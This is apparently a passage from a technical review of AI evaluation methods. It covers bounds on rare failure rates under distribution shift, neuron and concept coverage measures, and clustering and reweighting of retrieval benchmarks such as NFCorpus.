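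After 100,000 replies without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.003% on the failure rate for inputs distributed as in the test. If no input is more than five times as common in use as in the test, the bound for use is at most five times as high, or 0.015%. But if 0.1% of the inputs in use are of kinds that the test could never have drawn, and the rest are distributed as in the test, the model might fail on all of that 0.1%, and the bound becomes about 0.103%. Further testing on the old distribution would hardly lower it. Good–Turing estimation can't detect this 0.1% either, because it only estimates what a sample missed from the distribution it was drawn from.

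Extrapolating the worst case is even less reliable. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. An input that occurs once in a million queries hardly changes the distribution, but it will appear about a thousand times in a billion. They also deliberately used only the mildest type of attack in the test and other types in deployment, and the typical forecast error grew from 1.8 orders of magnitude to 3.7.

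Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its highest scores follow the line. This reduced the average squared error by a factor of about 60, with or without the deliberate difference. But the training needed examples of the attacks used in deployment, so the remedy helps only with changes that a developer can already sample.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) defines an artificial distribution of prompts and makes claims only about that distribution, so it does not have to assume that test prompts match those in real use. Its method, RareTrap, uses a second model to turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). It keeps the 10% of prompts that cause the worst behaviour, generates variations of them and repeats. Each round reaches prompts that are ten times rarer, so if 30% of the prompts cause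 failures after two rounds, the estimated probability of failure is 0.3%.

For Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimated probability of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens was 54.5% under one distribution of prompts and 0.93% under another. Eshra and colleagues regard these as answers to different questions, not as two measurements of one failure rate. Using the same distribution for every model makes the comparison between them fair, but none of the figures estimates how often users would see the problem.

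Evaluators can correct for known differences between the test and actual use, for example by giving more weight to programming requests if the test has too few. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) point out in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that established corrections handle only observable differences. Their method calculates how bad performance could be for a given strength of the unobserved differences. The evaluator still has to judge what strength is plausible, unless labelled data from actual use are available.

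Records of past use can't establish what users will type next, because that also depends on the model's replies and the design of the product. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes this argument and concludes that specifying a probability distribution over inputs does not establish that future conversations will follow it. Recent data should at least be closer to future use. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* reports that language changes systematically over time, and that accounting for this makes evaluators more likely to pick the model that will perform best later. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release. A developer could then refit the line to current queries and forecast how much longer the risk will stay low.

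## Measuring which concepts a benchmark covers

Estimating the missing mass requires a random sample, and most benchmarks aren't random samples. But for any set of questions, an evaluator can divide the possible inputs into parts and count how many the questions reach. SORRY-Bench does this with categories that people chose. Newer methods derive the parts automatically, from a model's internal activity or from a collection of documents. In this section, coverage means the share of the parts that a benchmark includes, or how strongly the benchmark represents each part.

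### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Programmers have long measured how much of a program their tests run. One measure, statement coverage, is the share of statements that at least one test runs. Low coverage means that much of the code is untested, but high coverage doesn't show that the program is correct.

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the average of the whole numbers from n to m, rounded and written in binary, or −1 if n is greater than m. A faulty version leaves out the check for n being greater than m. A test with n = 1 and m = 5 gets the right answer and runs every statement in this version, so statement coverage is 100%. Statement coverage counts only the code that is present, so it can't reveal the missing check. Only a test with n greater than m, such as n = 7 and m = 5, exposes the fault.

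Statement coverage is even less useful for neural networks, because they run much the same code whatever the input, and their behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned in training. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single random input ran all the code in most of the systems they tested. They proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's neurons (its small computing units) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The single random input had a neuron coverage of less than 10%.

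The neuron coverage figure depends on the threshold. In a six-neuron example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the same input gives 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at a threshold of 0.75.

DeepXplore searched for inputs that both raised neuron coverage and made similar networks disagree, and it found thousands of errors. One driving model steered correctly when shown a photograph of a road but turned into the guard rail when the photograph was slightly darker. Because DeepXplore pursued both goals at once, these errors don't show that raising coverage helped. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults found in such studies more likely came from the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network, than from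 high coverage.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether test sets that activate more of a network's neurons are better at exposing its faults. They modified two methods of making adversarial examples to increase this neuron coverage, and generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with success in fooling the network in only 2 of 64 comparisons, and a negative correlation in 33. The images also tended to look less natural as coverage rose. The researchers stress that these are correlations and don't call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against generating tests with the goal of increasing it. All the faults in the study came from adversarial examples, so the results may not apply to a network's mistakes on ordinary inputs.

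Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties. A test set made up of extreme cases may reveal many faults while leaving most ordinary inputs untested. They also say that a coverage score should never fall when an evaluator adds tests, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum.

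Neural Coverage, a 2023 measure based on how much neurons' outputs vary, fails these conditions. If two inputs produce outputs of 10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs that produce 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger set still contains both original inputs.

### Concepts inside a language model

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) also examines a model's internal activity, but it counts concepts instead of neurons. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses the same numbers to represent many different things. The paper's method, Competency Gaps, therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild the list from a large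 dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. One pattern might be active mainly in text about football and another mainly in apologies. A language model then labels each pattern based on the passages in which that pattern is most active.

Bohacek and colleagues call these patterns concepts. Their dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B has about 65,000. For each question in a benchmark, they average a concept's activation over the tokens, so that long questions don't count for more. They add up these averages over all the questions and compare the total with that of a typical concept:

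coverage ratio = total activation of the concept / average total activation over all concepts

A ratio of 1 means that the benchmark activates the concept as much as it activates the average concept. The table shows an invented benchmark with four concepts, before and after the evaluator adds more arithmetic questions.

| Concept | Activation before | Ratio before | Activation after | Ratio after |
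|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 6 | 2.00 | 18 | 3.00 |
| Prices | 3 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Football | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Refusing a request | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.17 |

The average activation rises from 3 to 6, so the ratios of the other three concepts halve, even though no questions were removed. The coverage ratio therefore fails Kim and colleagues' condition that adding tests should never lower the score. Repeating every question ten times would leave all the ratios unchanged, because they describe the balance of a benchmark and not the amount of testing.

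### Results for ten benchmarks

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to ten benchmarks: two on factual accuracy, two on mathematics, four on reasoning and two on social bias. A concept's overall score is its average ratio across the ten. For Llama 3.1 8B, a few concepts scored far above the rest. The most covered concepts mainly concerned sports news and the start of a new conversation. One was labelled as discussions of English Premier League football, "especially about Manchester teams".

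None of the ten benchmarks is meant to test knowledge of football, so the football result shows that the score measures what a benchmark's text mentions, which can differ from what its questions test. A high average can also come from a single benchmark. A concept with a ratio of 50 in one benchmark and zero in the other nine would score 5, while a concept with a ratio of 2 in all ten would score 2.

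Many of the least covered concepts were about the assistant itself, such as discussing the user's messages or keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for role-play. Another 314 concepts, a little under 1% of the dictionary, were missing from all ten benchmarks. They included explaining the assistant's limitations, explaining why it needs more information, and regulatory compliance.

These gaps are plausible, because exam-style benchmarks seldom require a model to set boundaries or ask for clarification. But for these benchmarks the formula uses only the text of the questions, and a concept like "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" describes a reply, so it may hardly be active in the question even if a good answer would need it. Bohacek and colleagues included the replies when they analysed conversations from Chatbot Arena, and rejecting inappropriate requests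 was still among the least covered concepts, so leaving out the replies probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

Most concepts have little to do with any particular benchmark. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each concept in the Llama dictionary by whether it could plausibly affect accuracy on each benchmark. The share labelled relevant ranged from 4.9% for WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, to 34.5% for Vectara's test of factual accuracy. It was 9.8% for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, so a good test of that subject should miss a large share of the dictionary. Nine of the ten benchmarks missed at least 30% of all concepts, but that figure includes concepts irrelevant to them.

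Missing concepts are more informative when they are relevant to the benchmark. Gemini also identified some of these, such as the objective assessment of evidence, which was missing from AGI Eval, a set of exam questions. An evaluator would still need to read the questions, because an exam can require students to weigh evidence without using words that activate that concept.

The method also labels the lowest tenth of the remaining concepts as underrepresented. Every set of benchmarks has a lowest tenth, however balanced it is, so the number of underrepresented concepts doesn't measure how good the coverage is.

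### A different dictionary

Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis with dictionaries from other models. With the dictionary from Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has about 16,000 concepts, the distribution of scores and the themes were similar, but the individual concepts did not match one to one. For example, the Llama dictionary has a concept for explaining how long something takes, and the closest concept in the Gemma dictionary covers dates and number sequences in general. The share of concepts that Gemini judged relevant to Natural Questions, a test of factual questions, was 31% with the Llama dictionary and 53% with the Gemma dictionary.

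Individual gaps can be artefacts of the dictionary. In a dictionary for a DeepSeek model, "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry" was among the concepts missing from the ten benchmarks, even though they include GSM8K and MATH, which contain thousands of mathematics questions. Other concepts in that dictionary probably respond to the mathematics instead, or the label may be wrong. An evaluator who took the gap literally would add more mathematics questions unnecessarily.

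The researchers confirmed other gaps by checking the benchmarks. In MMLU, the method found little overlap between concepts related to Cuba and military conflict, and between those related to historical events and the Middle East. A keyword search and a manual review found no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring. In SWE-Bench, the method found low coverage of compilation and computer security, and none of the benchmark's 12 software projects is a compiler or a security tool. These checks show that the method can find real gaps, but the researchers chose which examples to report, so it's unclear what share of the gaps it finds are real.

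Dropping a random fifth of the questions barely changed the scores across 100 trials. This shows that the scores are repeatable with one dictionary, but it doesn't show that the dictionary divides the subject matter sensibly. A dictionary also can't reveal a gap in a subject that the model doesn't represent.

### Grouping the subject matter of a search test

An evaluator can instead take the parts from the material that a system has to handle. Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Averages*, did this at Scale AI for retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents, often so that a language model can answer questions from them. Their method, semantic stratification, has four steps:

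1. A language model lists the people, substances, methods and other things that each document mentions.
2. The researchers merge different names for the same thing.
3. A program links things with similar meanings.
4. An algorithm divides the resulting network into clusters of closely linked items.

One cluster contains fruit juices and smoothies along with bladder infections, which medical researchers often study together with cranberry juice. The evaluator then counts the test queries in each cluster and has a language model write new ones for any cluster that has too few.

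The researchers applied the method to NFCorpus, a benchmark with 323 queries about 3,633 documents on medicine and nutrition. Twenty-six clusters contained 17.3% of the documents but received 1.1% of the queries. The cluster on immune cells had 122 documents and one query. Tumour biology received roughly 30% of all queries, according to *Coverage Not Averages*, the company's blog post on the research (Klearman, Revutchi and Garg, 2026).

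The next table compares the original queries with a similar number that the researchers generated to fill the gaps.

| Measure of coverage | Original queries | Generated queries |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters with at least one query | 51% | 90% |
| Documents in clusters with at least five queries | 11% | 53% |

The original benchmark is half complete if one query is enough to cover a cluster, but only 11% complete if five are needed. One query is rarely enough, because scores vary widely within a cluster. On a scale from 0 to 1, one retrieval system's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.29 within clusters. The standard error of a cluster's average is therefore about 0.29 with one query, 0.13 with five, and 0.05 with about 34.

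The standard deviation over all queries was 0.31, only slightly higher than within clusters, so clustering explained just an eighth of the variance. Queries about the same subject could differ greatly in difficulty, and success on one was weak evidence of success on the others.

The number of clusters depends on a setting the evaluator chooses. Klearman and colleagues tried values that produced between 155 and 669 clusters from the same documents. Statistical modelling is a single cluster when there are few, but splits into survival analysis, meta-analysis and significance testing when there are more. One query about meta-analysis would then cover one cluster out of three instead of one out of one.

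Measured coverage also depends on the rule for assigning queries to clusters. The paper reports 182 clusters without a query in one place and 42 in another, out of about 370. It also describes two rules, one based on what the query mentions and the other on which documents answer it, which may explain the difference.

### Reweighting the groups

Once an evaluator has a score for each group, the overall score depends on how much each group counts. If w_k is the share of the target distribution in group k and μ_k is the system's average score in that group, then:

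overall score = w_1μ_1 + w_2μ_2 + ... + w_Kμ_K

An ordinary average weights each group by its share of the test queries. If a medical benchmark has 90 queries about nutrition and 10 about statistics, nutrition gets 90% of the weight, even if users ask about the two subjects equally often.

| | Nutrition | Statistics | Average over test queries | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.760 | 0.600 |
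| System B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.735 | 0.675 |

System A scores higher on the benchmark, but system B is better for these users. Reweighting corrects the bias without any new queries, but it makes the result less precise. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error for one system rises from 0.03 to 0.05, because half of the result now depends on ten queries. Sampling 50 queries from each group would bring it back to 0.03. Reweighting could not correct the bias if the benchmark had no statistics queries.

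Klearman and colleagues found a similar reversal with real systems when they compared search models from OpenAI and Cohere on 1,000 resampled versions of NFCorpus. OpenAI's model scored higher in 32.2% of the versions when every query counted equally, and in 63.3% when every cluster counted equally. Neither figure is close to 0% or 100%, so the benchmark didn't clearly separate the two models under either weighting.

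Weighting clusters equally isn't neutral, because splitting a cluster in two doubles the weight of its subject. Weighting them by number of documents can give too much weight to subjects that users rarely ask about. The untested clusters in NFCorpus span more than 1,700 documents and mostly concern research methods, such as clinical trial designs and statistical techniques. Medical papers routinely mention their methods, but someone looking for advice on diet may never ask about them. Leaving out those clusters is reasonable for that person but could be a serious gap for a medical researcher.

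Scale's experience shows why the weights should come from users where possible. The company built a benchmark with a customer, improved a retrieval system until it scored very well, and then found during trial use that the benchmark didn't represent people's real queries. Grouping the customer's documents could have revealed neglected subjects, but not how often people would ask about them or in what words. Klearman and colleagues recommend reporting a score for each cluster when the mix of real queries is unknown. This avoids having to choose weights, but the scores still depend on how the clusters are chosen.

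### Evidence that would validate a coverage score

A coverage score is useful for finding weaknesses if raising it produces tests that reveal more failures. Larger test sets tend to have higher coverage and to reveal more failures anyway, so a fair comparison has to use sets of the same size.

Tambon and colleagues measured how well tests of computer programs cover the programs' written requirements. They split each program's instructions into requirements, roughly one per sentence, and used a language model to decide which requirements each test covered. A test counted as covering a requirement if the model assigned the test a higher probability when the model gave more weight to that requirement. Test sets with higher coverage tended to find more faults, even after accounting for the number of tests. Tests generated to raise requirement coverage found 49% and 57% of the faults on two programming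 benchmarks, compared with 18% and 24% for tests generated to raise code coverage. But this method needs written requirements, and nobody has a complete list of requirements for an ability such as reasoning.

Klearman and colleagues wrote new queries for two of the untested clusters in NFCorpus. Three retrieval systems scored between 0.80 and 0.87 on cancer cell lines but only 0.34 to 0.48 on statistical methods. The low scores show that a gap in the original benchmark's coverage had hidden a weakness. But two clusters are too few to show that systems are more likely to be weak on untested subjects than on tested ones.

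Competency Gaps has weaker support of this kind. Besides coverage, it estimates how well a model does on each concept, and it gave the small model Qwen3-4B a low score on foreign languages and names. To check this score, Bohacek and colleagues ran one logic problem ten times with unnamed characters and ten times with characters called Omar and Mahmoud. Accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The test also had no version with English names, so it can't separate the effect of foreign names from the effect of using names at all.

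Competency Gaps also compares its method with AutoDetect, an earlier tool that looks for weaknesses in 116 categories. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method identified 42 of the 43 weak categories that AutoDetect had found, but it also classed all 73 other categories as weak. A method that flags 115 of 116 categories will agree with almost any list of weaknesses, so this result doesn't show that the method can tell strong categories from weak ones.

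A better test would have two groups of question writers each write the same number of new questions, say 500. The first group would write about subjects with low coverage scores, and the second would write without seeing the scores. People who didn't know which group had written a question would then confirm the model's failures and sort them by type. If the first group's questions revealed more types of failure missed by the original benchmark than the second group's did, the scores would be useful for finding weaknesses. Testing whether the scores also help to estimate average performance would require production traffic. Researchers could then check whether the reweighted score is closer than the ordinary average to the model's success rate with users.
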